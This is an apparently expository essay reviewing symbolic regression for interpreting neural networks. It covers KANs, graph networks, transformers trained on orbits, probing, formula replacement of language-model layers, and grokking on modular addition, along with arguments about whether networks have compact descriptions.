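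| Predicted quantity | Test R², standard KAN | Test R², S2KAN | Readable edges, standard KAN | Readable edges, S2KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | 0.911 | 0.912 | 10.5% | 22.4% |
| Strength of concrete | 0.915 | 0.894 | 0% | 77.8% |
| Output of a power plant | 0.932 | 0.937 | 0% | 35.5% |
| Critical temperature of superconductors | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0% | 19.4% |

Standard KANs score between 34% and 83%, and S2KANs between 66% and 94%, with up to three functions per edge and a minimum R² of 0.99. The score is somewhat biased towards S2KANs, because they can train with some of the same functions that the test uses.

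Bagrow and Bongard point out that a network can score 100% and still be hard to read. Their typical model of concrete strength has 61 active functions feeding into one another. In one such model, age contributes mainly through the logarithm of age followed by a straight line and two waves. The waves don't match how concrete hardens, and the predicted strength may not keep rising beyond the ages they tested. Even so, the S2KANs made fewer physical mistakes than the standard KANs. They predicted that concrete would weaken noticeably with age for 8.8% of recipes, compared with 63.5% for the standard KANs.

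Too much simplification can also remove essential behavior. In a simulated food chain with chaotic population swings, a strong penalty on open switches cut the typical model from 405 parameters to about 88. It still predicted the next step with little error, but it was no longer chaotic. With a weaker penalty, the typical model had about 178 parameters and was still chaotic.

### Comparison by domain

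The table sets these systems beside the ones from earlier sections. For the particles, it gives the results of networks with a bottleneck.

| Domain | Part with its own formula | Inputs to that part | Law known beforehand? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated particles | edge model | 7 variables for a pair of particles | yes | all four tested force laws |
| Solar system | edge model | 2 masses, displacement and distance | yes | Newton's law and estimates of the masses |
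| Dark matter halos | edge model and node model | properties of two halos, then of one halo with its summed message | no | a new formula, more accurate than a hand-made one |
| Dusty plasma | interaction network | 1 distance and 4 heights | partly | new measurements, but no new formula |
| Bacterial growth | network for the rates of change | 4 quantities | yes | two of three equations; the third lacked its smallest term |
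| Lorenz system | network between encoder and decoder | 3 learned coordinates | yes | good predictions, but some wrong terms |
| Fields on grids | edge model and node model | values and gradients at neighbouring points, coordinates and time | yes | mostly solutions, or rules for one particular flow |
| Physics-informed networks | whole network | time, and position for two of the systems | yes, and part of the training | exact solutions |
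| KANs | a single edge | 1 number | yes for the ten equations, no for the four datasets | formulas that depend on the replacement method |

Symbolic regression is easier on a component with few inputs, but the formula it finds isn't necessarily meaningful. Each KAN edge takes only one input, yet its shape can be arbitrary because other edges can compensate. The edge model for particles takes more inputs but has much less freedom when its messages are short. The linear encoder restricts the Lorenz network in a similar way.

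The graph network's structure suits fields on grids, but little in the experiments required it to use the messages. A better test would leave coordinates and time out of the node formula, train on many starting patterns, and check the recovered rule on a pattern not used in training.

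## Trying it on transformers, whose parts have no assigned roles

Before training starts, the researcher decides that an edge model will receive two bodies and send one message. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have no parts with roles assigned in this way. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are usually pieces of words but can also stand for numbers such as coordinates. It gives each token a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts take the whole vector as input and add their output to it.

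This shared vector causes the same problem as a message with 100 entries, but on a larger scale. No entry is reserved for a quantity such as the distance between two bodies, and a later layer can add to or cancel what an earlier one wrote. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points to superposition, in which a network stores quantities along overlapping directions of the vector. A feed-forward part has clear inputs and outputs, but too many of them. In the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, it takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536, so describing it would take 1,536 formulas with up to 1,536 variables each.

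Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by redesigning the transformer so that each part writes its result to a new entry instead of adding it to the old ones, and each arithmetic part normally reads only two entries. PySR can then fit each arithmetic part separately, and they report that it reliably finds exact expressions, such as 2u₁ + u₂. They identify the attention parts by testing whether they follow simple rules, such as copying the value a fixed number of places back. This works on small algorithmic tasks, such as computing the parity of the last two bits in a sequence, but only because the design gives every part a narrow role.

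### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether an ordinary transformer learns Newtonian mechanics from orbits alone. They simulated solar systems with one to ten planets and left out gravity between planets, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. They recorded positions every week or every six months and sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens of this data to predict the next token.

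The model predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to output forces. Fine-tuning continues training an already trained network on a new task, which changes its weights. In the first test, they used the planets of our solar system and supplied 1% of the true force vectors. The transformer predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

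For the second test, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the force, using 9,000 systems with one planet each and two points from each of 1,000 test systems. They gave PySR the transformer's predictions for 1,000 random test points, along with the true masses and distances, and repeated this with five samples.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
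| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. If m₁ is the planet's mass, it is at most 0.001 solar masses, so the formula for sample 2 is constant at about 0.54, to within a few parts in a million. In samples 3 and 4, the terms 0.48/m₁ and 1/m₁ reach the millions for the lightest planets, so a tiny change in mass moves the sine through its whole range.

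The search settings weren't at fault. As a control, Vafa and colleagues predicted each force by finding the two training examples with the most similar true masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law from those predictions in all five samples.

They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which should make both masses easier to infer. The search then returned m₁/exp(r), which correctly weakens with distance but has the wrong shape and lacks m₂. In a smaller experiment, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received 10 of 450 force values per orbit and had to fill in the rest. Most of their predictions were poor, although the prompt did not identify the values as forces.

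### What the five formulas can show

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one set of test systems. If a good short formula existed for that network's output, the search should have found roughly the same one from each random sample of 1,000 points. More likely, none of the formulas it tried fitted well, and it returned a different poor fit each time. Vafa and colleagues don't report errors for the five formulas, so readers can't judge how well they fit.

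The regression also used the network's outputs after fine-tuning. Vafa and colleagues did not isolate an internal component or fit a formula to one, so their experiment did not test the procedure that worked for graph networks. They tested behaviour because the internals of large networks are hard to interpret and may not reflect how a network acts on new data. Their result is evidence about what the transformer does when it has to learn forces from a few examples. It leaves open whether the network computed anything like a force before fine-tuning, since fine-tuning may have failed to use such a quantity or may have damaged it.

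The force sizes were also an unfair target in one respect, because the force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, which varied by a factor of 10,000 but has almost no effect on the orbit. The transformer could learn the mass only by memorising the two labelled points from each test system, while the control received the masses directly. The forces can span more than nine powers of ten, and Vafa and colleagues chose the final network by its squared error, not by relative errors like the ones Lemos and colleagues used for the solar system.

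These objections don't explain the poor force vectors for our solar system. For that test, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces along each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass and most of the spread in the sizes of the forces. The fine-tuned transformer did fail to follow Newton's law, but the solar system test is better evidence of this than the five formulas are.

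### Probing the network before fine-tuning

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and examined the network before any fine-tuning. They used a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a layer's activations (the numbers the layer outputs), with the weights chosen so that the sum approximates a known quantity. Fitting the probe does not change the network.

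The probe's output at one of the later layers had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force on 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits. A linear probe on the raw inputs reached only 0.45, so the transformer had done some useful computation. After all the weights were fine-tuned, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the true force. Fine-tuning also made speed and distance harder to decode from the activations, but not mass.

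Internò and colleagues blame narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had a mass of 1. That description fits the test on our own solar system. But Vafa and colleagues say they drew star masses between 0.5 and 5 for the force sizes, so the explanation may not extend to the five formulas.

They then ran symbolic regression on the probe's output and obtained

F ≈ P(r, m₂) + 1/r²

where P is a leftover expression that they treat as noise. This is closer to Newton's law than anything in the table, but it isn't Newton's law. The star's mass should multiply 1/r², and here it appears only in the leftover part.

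The inverse-square term may also come partly from the probe, because Internò and colleagues fitted it to the true forces. A correlation of 0.91 doesn't establish the exponent either. For distances spread evenly between 1 and 3, the correlation between 1/r and 1/r² is 0.99, so a layer that encoded 1/r could score just as well.

Successful decoding also does not show that the network uses the quantity. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer that performs symbolic regression and isolated 28 of its internal circuits. They found that probes mainly picked up features that correlate with the output, not features that cause it. To test whether the orbit network uses the force, one could change its activations along the probe's direction and see whether the predicted orbit bends as it would under a changed force.

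### From Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked what it would take for a transformer to learn forces. They describe the 2025 result as a failure of forces to emerge in the network's internal representations, although Vafa and colleagues hadn't tested those representations. They also wanted to build in less physics than Lemos and colleagues had, and proposed three general changes.

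**Spatial smoothness.** When a network sorts coordinates into 7,000 bins, each bin starts with its own random vector, so two neighbouring positions look unrelated. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released and tried to read each coordinate from these vectors with a weighted sum. The R² was about 0.86. In a simpler test on sine waves, they found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52V^1.33/D^1.15

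where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for the same quality. Using the coordinates directly, as ordinary numbers, avoids the problem.

They say the poor map rules out learning gravity, since a network can't compute a force without an accurate distance. But the same network predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must have used much more precise positions than those read out from the first vectors.

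When a network uses ordinary numbers, small errors in each prediction carry into the next and grow. Some of the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the past positions during training. With a suitable amount of noise, networks using ordinary numbers outperformed those using bins at every training set size.

**A short context.** The context is the number of past positions the network receives. Newton's law needs only two, because for a short time step Δt

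r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_previous + (Δt)²a

where a is the acceleration at the current position. With many past positions, a network can instead work out the ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both solutions. For the ellipse, they tried to decode the lengths of its two axes and a vector that gives its direction and elongation. The table lists the approximate R² from the best layer.

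| Context | Force | Shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the long context also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to a hundred noisy positions is more reliable than a force computed from two. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the geometric solution, so a researcher who wants the network to compute forces has to shorten the context.

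The task was simpler than the original one because every orbit had the same central mass. The force therefore depended only on the planet's position, and there were no masses to learn. With the central mass fixed, two positions also determine the whole ellipse, which may be why a network with the short context still encodes the ellipse's shape fairly well.

Liu and colleagues did not fit a formula to any part of these networks. They used a probe to show that a weighted sum of activations can reproduce the force. They list their reliance on probing as a limitation, because a probe finds only quantities that the researcher already knows to look for. A formula search would be practical here, because with a context of two, the entire network has four inputs and two outputs, while the edge models in the particle experiments have twelve inputs.

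### Formulas for a language model's arithmetic

Tan and colleagues applied SymTorch to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. They asked it to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the 1s in strings of six binary digits. A program extracted the number from each written answer, and PySR searched for a formula relating the answers to the numbers in the question. As in the orbit study, the search used only the model's inputs and outputs.

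For all the tasks except counting, the correct equation was on PySR's list, but another formula had the highest score. For multiplication it was

x₁(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

Tan and colleagues interpret the additional terms as systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. The extra term here usually changes the answer by less than 0.1%, but it becomes large when sin x₀ is close to 0.053. Among three-digit numbers, this happens mainly at 132, 223, 842 and 933, where the term is at least 90 times x₁, even allowing for rounding in the printed constants. There is no apparent reason for a language model to take the sine of a whole number. The term probably appears because it fit a few badly wrong answers that happened to fall near those values, and if so, the formula describes the sample rather than a method of multiplying.

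The published temperature formula is

1/((x₀ − 168.86)(x₀ − 129.65)) + x₀/(x₀ − 51.87) + 33.79

which gives about 32 for 30 °C, where the right answer is 86. Either the formula contains a misprint or the score picked a very poor fit.

The formula chosen for counting is a long product that ignores the last two digits of the string. Tan and colleagues suggest a possible link to theorems showing that transformers with limited numerical precision can't count exactly when inputs can be arbitrarily long. But these strings all had six digits, so the theorems don't rule out a correct count. There are only 64 such strings, so a table of the model's answers would have shown all its errors without a formula.

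### Replacing feed-forward layers

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to the feed-forward parts of a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. To make the search manageable, they first compressed the inputs and outputs with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They kept 32 input directions and 8 output directions, so each layer needed eight formulas with up to 32 variables. PySR fitted these to 6,000 samples, using addition, multiplication, inverses, sines and exponentials.

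They measured the damage by perplexity on Wikipedia text. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 10.79, meaning it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 11 equally likely tokens. They compared the formulas with two controls, one that kept the original feed-forward part but compressed its inputs and outputs, and one that skipped the part. They replaced the least important layers first.

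| Layers replaced | Added perplexity: compression and formulas | Added perplexity: compression only | Added perplexity: layers skipped | Gain in speed with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 4.8% |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 9.8% |
| 5 | 3.42 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 12.6% |
| 6 | 4.26 | 5.64 | 5.67 | 15.4% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% |

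For up to three layers, compression alone reduces performance almost exactly as much as compression with formulas. Tan and colleagues conclude that the compression causes the drop, not the formulas. This also means that the eight formulas only had to approximate what remained of a layer's output after compression had removed most of it.

The first two layers, which were not replaced, behaved very differently from those that were. In a test of each layer on its own, compressing the second layer raised perplexity by 4.8, while compressing it and using formulas raised perplexity by 1,982. One possible cause is an inverse or an exponential in the formulas that produced enormous values on unfamiliar inputs.

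With seven layers replaced, the model ran 18.7% faster and used 18.7% less memory. Tan and colleagues claim that all the versions with one to seven replaced layers are on the Pareto front for speed and perplexity among models of similar size. But in their measurements, Llama-3.2-1B has the same perplexity as the version with five replaced layers (14.21) and is 14% faster. Llama-3.2-1B is also faster than the versions with six and seven replaced layers and has lower perplexity. Perplexities aren't strictly comparable between models that split text into different tokens.

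### Why a working replacement may explain nothing

The replaced model still predicts text fairly well, mostly because of the parts that Tan and colleagues left unchanged. Each feed-forward part only adds to the shared vector, so removing one leaves the other layers' contributions in place. Skipping the least important one raises perplexity by just 0.57. Replacing it with formulas raises perplexity by 0.44, about a fifth less. With more layers replaced, the increase is between a quarter and a third smaller than if those layers were skipped.

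Even this benefit may not come from the formulas' structure. Principal component analysis subtracts the average output before compressing and adds it back afterwards, so some of the benefit could come from that constant average. The experiment didn't include a control that replaced each layer with its average output, which would have measured how much.

The results for seven layers also suggest that the formulas aren't faithful copies of the feed-forward parts they replaced. The compression control, which still uses the original parts, adds 10.06 to the perplexity. Perfect copies would add the same amount, but the formulas add only 6.38. They may do better because their outputs are steadier when earlier layers have already changed the vector.

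Even an accurate formula would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows what its variables stand for. In Newton's law, m₂ is the mass of a body, which astronomers can measure independently of the network. Here, each variable is the vector's position along one of 32 directions, selected because the vectors vary a lot along them. That variation can have little effect on the prediction, as it did for the entries of unpenalised messages, and a single direction can mix many unrelated features of the text. Tan and colleagues print none of these formulas and present the experiment as a way to make models faster. To explain a layer, a researcher would first have to establish what the directions represent, then use a formula to predict how the model's output changes when the position along one of them is altered.

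## Telling a failed search from a function with no short formula

Symbolic regression can fail on part of a network for at least four reasons. The part may represent the quantity in the wrong coordinates, spread over many units. It may compute only a fragment of a function while another component computes the rest. The search may have missed a formula that exists. Or the function may have no short formula in the variables the researcher chose.

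| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong coordinates | Fit weighted sums of units, or reorder the inputs in a way the task suggests | A short formula appears in the new coordinates but not in others |
| One function split among components | Treat neighbouring components as one and fit their joint output | The joint output has a short formula and the separate outputs don't |
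| A missed formula | Run the same search on data made from known formulas of similar length | The search often fails to recover them |
| No short formula | Measure how the error on new data falls as formulas get longer, and how many variables the output depends on | The error falls slowly, or the output needs more variables than a short formula can hold |

Finding a good short formula shows that the function has one, but a failed search never fully proves that none exists. Concluding that there is no short formula therefore depends partly on ruling out other causes of the failure.

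### A distributed code with a short formula

In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a limit, as hours do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised those pairs early on but began to get the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

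The feed-forward part of the network has 512 units, and none of them stands for the sum. Nanda and colleagues worked out by hand, without symbolic regression, what the units do together. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It uses five such circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds angles with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

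For each possible answer c, the network outputs a score, and the highest score wins. The scores are close to

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

where the sum runs over the five circles and each αₖ is a constant. For the right answer, every cosine equals 1. A single wave would leave near-ties: with k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still gets a cosine of 0.998, because 14 × 8 is one less than 113. But with k = 35 the same wrong answer gets −0.99.

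This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the scores. It has 54 symbols, or 34 if the researcher supplies a + b − c as a single variable. A search capped at 25 symbols, like the one on the 2026 particle networks, would have missed it either way. Searching for one wave at a time would be easier. For k = 14, a suitable weighted sum of the units' outputs is about 44.1 cos(w(a + b)). This expression has eight symbols and accounts for 93% of the sum's variance.

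Individual units are messier. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic in the sines and cosines at one frequency explains over 85% of the variance. Fitting the units separately would produce hundreds of partial formulas, none of which is the sum.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network depends on these waves. The five waves occupy ten directions in the units' outputs, a sine and a cosine for each. Keeping only those directions halved the loss (the measure of error used in training). Removing them raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely. This is much better evidence than the replacement of feed-forward layers in Qwen2.5, where the rest of the network could do most of the computation.

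A search that used only the network's inputs and final answers could have found an even shorter formula, (a + b) mod 113, if its operators had included remainders. That formula is exact, but it contains no waves, so it describes the network's behaviour without describing its method.

### What later work changed

The wave formula describes only one kind of network. Zhong and colleagues found that other training settings lead to a different method, which they called the pizza, in contrast to the original clock (recounted in McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*). A pizza network averages the two points on a circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre, which is close to zero when the points are on opposite sides. A formula for this stage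 would have to contain a − b, which the clock formula does not. Both methods can occur in the same network.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) built on the clock result to study other operations, including permutations of lists. It proposed that networks combine elements much as the clock combines angles. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues refuted this for permutations by showing that networks trained on them under identical conditions use cosets. In ordinary arithmetic, for example, the whole numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 form a coset.

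McCracken and colleagues propose a more general method that covers clocks, pizzas and simpler networks. This method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. The number 113 is prime, so it has no smaller factors to supply such remainders, but each wave narrows down the answer in a similar, approximate way.

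They also prove that the number of waves needed grows only as the logarithm of the modulus. Their bound shows that, for a modulus of 113 and random, equally weighted frequencies, four frequencies are enough for at least a 50% chance that the right answer's score beats every other by a tenth of the maximum score. Six are enough for at least a 90% chance. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies.

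A network with one hidden layer and no trainable vectors for its inputs learns all 56 possible frequencies, so the same kind of formula would take 615 symbols. But if the 56 cosine waves have equal weights, they add up to 56 for the right answer and −½ for every wrong one, so the formula reduces to a one-line rule. A search over sums of cosines would be unlikely to find that rule.

### Multiplication in the wrong order

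Earlier studies of multiplication modulo a prime found no small set of frequencies. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that those studies had the numbers in the wrong order. Ordering them by discrete logarithm turns multiplication into addition. For example, the powers of 3 modulo 7, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. A number's discrete logarithm is its place in this sequence, counted from zero, so it is 2 for the number 2 and 3 for the number 6. These logarithms add to 5, and 3⁵ and 2 × 6 both equal 5 modulo 7.

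Nguyen trained a transformer of the same design on multiplication modulo 113 and looked for waves under both orderings. The Gini coefficient in the table is near 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and near 1 when a few dominate.

| | Usual order | Order of discrete logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the input vectors' frequencies | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Frequencies that stand out | 0 | 4 |
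| Units with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

Trying many orderings can turn up a pattern by chance, but there is little risk of that here because the task itself singles out the discrete logarithm. Any of 47 other numbers could replace 3 as the base, and each would give the same set of wave strengths, only at different frequencies.

Nguyen found the same mechanism with ten different primes. For 113, it appeared in about 80% of training runs, and Nguyen doesn't describe what the other runs learned. Nguyen also reports no tests that remove or replace the waves, so the evidence that the network relies on them is weaker than it is for addition.

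A longer search using a and b as variables and ordinary algebraic operators would not have helped much, but each wave again takes about eight symbols when the variables are the discrete logarithms of a and b. The right variables came from group theory here. For an unfamiliar function, researchers may have to learn them from data, as Tan and colleagues did with a linear encoder for the Lorenz system.

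### Fragments of one function

A similar repair works when the pieces of the formula are in different components. In the charged-particle networks, the edge model's messages may contain only the sender's electric field, which the node model then multiplies by the receiver's charge. To check, a researcher could move one sender while holding everything else fixed, record how the predicted acceleration changes, and fit a formula to that change. If Coulomb's law appears there and not in the messages, each model computes part of it.

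A second check is to retrain the network with other random seeds. If the design doesn't enforce a particular division, the division will probably differ between runs while the joint function stays the same.

The drawback of joining components is that the joint function usually has more inputs than either part. Joining all the components brings back the original problem of finding one formula for the whole network.

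### Measuring what the search can find

A failed search is evidence that a function has no short formula only if the program usually finds short formulas when they exist. To test this, the researcher can write down twenty formulas of plausible length, compute their values at the component's recorded inputs, add errors of a realistic size, and run the same search on each. Vafa and colleagues ran this kind of control when they checked that their search could recover Newton's law from a simpler predictor.

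Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a short formula exists. If the search recovers 95% of the known formulas, a failure on the real component lowers that probability to about 5%. If the search recovers 4%, as standard PySR did on the hard problems that Wang and colleagues used, a failure lowers it only to 49%.

Trying every formula is practical only at very short lengths. With ten symbols there are 10⁸ strings of length 8, which a program testing a million per second can check in under two minutes. Length 12 takes about twelve days and length 20 about three million years, not counting the time to fit constants. The inverse-square formula from the pruned network has 18 symbols, so an exhaustive search could not have ruled it out.

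The search may also find the right formula but score it lower than a wrong one, as happened with most of Llama's arithmetic. More searching won't fix this, because the failure is in selecting among the formulas already found.

### Almost all functions lack a short formula

Most functions have no short formula, so even a perfect search would fail to find one. Seven inputs that are each 0 or 1, plus the operators AND, OR and NOT, make ten symbols, so there are at most 10²⁰ formulas of length 20. The real number is lower, because most of these strings are meaningless and many of the rest are equivalent. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and a function can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions. At most one in 3.4 × 10¹⁸ of them has a formula of that length.

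If a formula is allowed to be wrong on up to 12 of the 128 combinations, it covers about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ different functions. Even then, all the formulas together cover less than 0.8% of the functions.

Adding an operator can greatly shorten the formula for one function, but most functions still have no short formula. XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With XOR, a formula that checks whether an odd number of the seven inputs are 1 takes 13 symbols, compared with 120 from nesting AND, OR and NOT in the obvious way. But adding XOR only raises the number of strings of length 20 to about 2⁶⁹. Whichever ten or eleven symbols we choose, strings of that length can express only a tiny fraction of the functions of seven inputs.

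The gap widens quickly with more inputs. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, point out that there are 2^(2ⁿ) yes-or-no functions of n binary inputs, so describing a typical one takes 2ⁿ bits. When n is above 260, that is more bits than there are atoms in the universe.

However, learned concepts are not random functions. A network can't learn a random function from examples, because the function's outputs for some inputs give no clue to its outputs for others. If a network generalises well on a concept, the concept must have some pattern, though that pattern may not fit into a short formula. The count therefore proves nothing about any one concept, but it does mean that a researcher needs a reason to expect a short formula.

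### Why physics is a favourable case

Physics offers several such reasons. Lin and colleagues note that energy functions in physics are usually polynomials of degree 2 to 4, that things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, and that the same laws often hold at every place and time.

These properties save an enormous number of coefficients. Take 1,000 successive air-pressure readings from a microphone, and suppose that the logarithm of a recording's probability is a quadratic polynomial in the readings. A general quadratic has 501,501 coefficients. If each reading interacts only with its neighbours, 3,000 remain, and if the rule is the same throughout the recording, only four do. (Lin and colleagues put the last two numbers at 2,000 and three, but a constant, a linear term, a squared term and a neighbour term make four.)

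Gravity between bodies fits this list imperfectly, since 1/r is not a polynomial and distant bodies also pull on each other. Its formula is short mainly because of symmetry and because the total pull on a body is the sum of the pulls from each of the others. Graph networks, by design, apply the same function to every pair and add the results.

Lin and colleagues also explain that what remains of a simple system is usually complicated if researchers leave out some of its variables or observe them only through an arbitrary transformation. A trained network may not reproduce even a simple polynomial law exactly, so its weights can be unreliable evidence of whether the law is simple.

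Their argument is about small networks, though, and a small network can still be far too big to read as a short formula. A table with one probability for every possible greyscale image of a million pixels would need 256^1,000,000 entries. By their estimate, a neural network reduces this to about 256 × 1,000,000 parameters, times some constant.

### A dog in pixels

*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) disputes the emphasis on low-degree polynomials. It argues that the functions that matter are those that recognise objects on the scale of dogs from input on the scale of pixels. Lin and colleagues themselves remark that it makes no sense to speak of polynomials or symmetries in a variable whose value is "cat".

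"Dog" probably has no short formula in pixels. If every operator combines at most two things, a formula with 35 symbols can contain at most 18 variables. No fixed set of 18 pixels in a megapixel photograph can reliably show whether it contains a dog, because the dog could be anywhere in the picture and facing any direction. Unlike the count of functions, this argument applies to "dog" specifically.

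It also suggests a test for other components. A researcher can train flexible networks to predict a component's output from only some of its inputs. If no set of 18 inputs gives the required accuracy, no 35-symbol formula in the component's inputs can either. Trying every set is usually impossible, so the researcher would drop the least useful inputs one at a time. The result would then be strong evidence rather than proof.

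The limit on variables disappears if one operator can act on many pixels at once. Average brightness depends on every pixel, but its formula needs only a few symbols if one of them means "sum over the image". The dark matter formula also uses a sum, adding up a contribution from every neighbouring halo.

Trigonometric formulas have also turned up inside an image network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a diffusion model (a network that generates images by removing noise) trained to do modular addition on pictures. The model encodes the pictures as periodic features and combines them with the same kind of identities as the transformer. But in the setting the study analysed in detail, each number always had the same picture, whereas pictures of dogs vary.

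A direct test of dog recognition would start with a unit or direction shown to respond to dogs. The researcher would then choose lower-level features with known meanings as the formula's variables and report the error on new photographs at each formula length. Neither the diffusion study nor the Qwen2.5 experiment included such a test.

### Lillicrap and Kording's argument

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that networks trained on complex tasks have any compact description. They think meaningful understanding has, at least so far, required compactness. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules cannot be beaten. Nobody has found such a list for Go, and Lillicrap and Kording expect that any short list would leave out many other rules that matter a great deal.

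According to Lillicrap and Kording, whether a network has a short description depends on the world it learns from. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No rule generates these facts, so a system has to store them. Lillicrap and Kording argue that most of the information in a capable network is like this. They recommend instead studying the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, which fit into a few pages of code.

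As evidence, they cite work on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers could not readily compress these networks below about 100,000 parameters, and the compressed versions were no easier to read. Even at one bit each, 100,000 parameters hold more than 800 times as much information as 35 symbols from an alphabet of ten. But 100,000 was the limit of compression methods as of 2019, and a much shorter description could exist that no one has found.

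If Lillicrap and Kording are right that a component relies on thousands of small rules, its error should fall gradually as the formulas get more complex, without the sharp drop seen for force laws. For the pruned network under the inverse-square law, for example, the error hardly changed up to complexity 10 and then fell by 85% over the next four formulas.

However, the argument has to be about descriptions that a person can follow or a computer can use in a reasonable time, not about length alone. Perfect play in Go can be described very briefly as trying every possible continuation to the end of the game, but a program that did this would take far too long to run. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, learned by playing against itself, so in principle its weights could be described by giving the rules of Go, the training code and the random choices made during training.

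The argument is also about whole networks, but symbolic regression can be applied to a single component. A network that stores thousands of unrelated facts can still have one component that follows a simple rule.

### Richer descriptions

Lillicrap and Kording accept that an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks may exist, but they require that people be able to use it to write an image recogniser in high-level code, without training one.

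The discrete logarithm is a small step in that direction, since adding this one symbol to the vocabulary made a disordered network readable. The addition is fair because a one-line rule defines the symbol. A symbol that simply meant "dog" would give a formula one symbol long but explain nothing. A formula's length must therefore include the definitions of any new symbols it uses.

Programs are a richer language than formulas because they can repeat steps, store results and branch. Zhang and colleagues, for example, recovered programs from their redesigned transformers. The counting argument still applies to programs, since there are no more short programs than short strings of symbols, but programs help when the network's method involves loops or memory.

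Training itself can make a network more compressible. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a network's internal complexity typically falls during grokking, as the network discards memorised examples. For modular addition, storing the answers to the roughly 3,830 training pairs would take about 26,000 bits, while the wave formula needs a few hundred. This saving is possible because arithmetic follows an exact rule. A network can't compress a fact about a song in the same way, because no shorter rule produces it.

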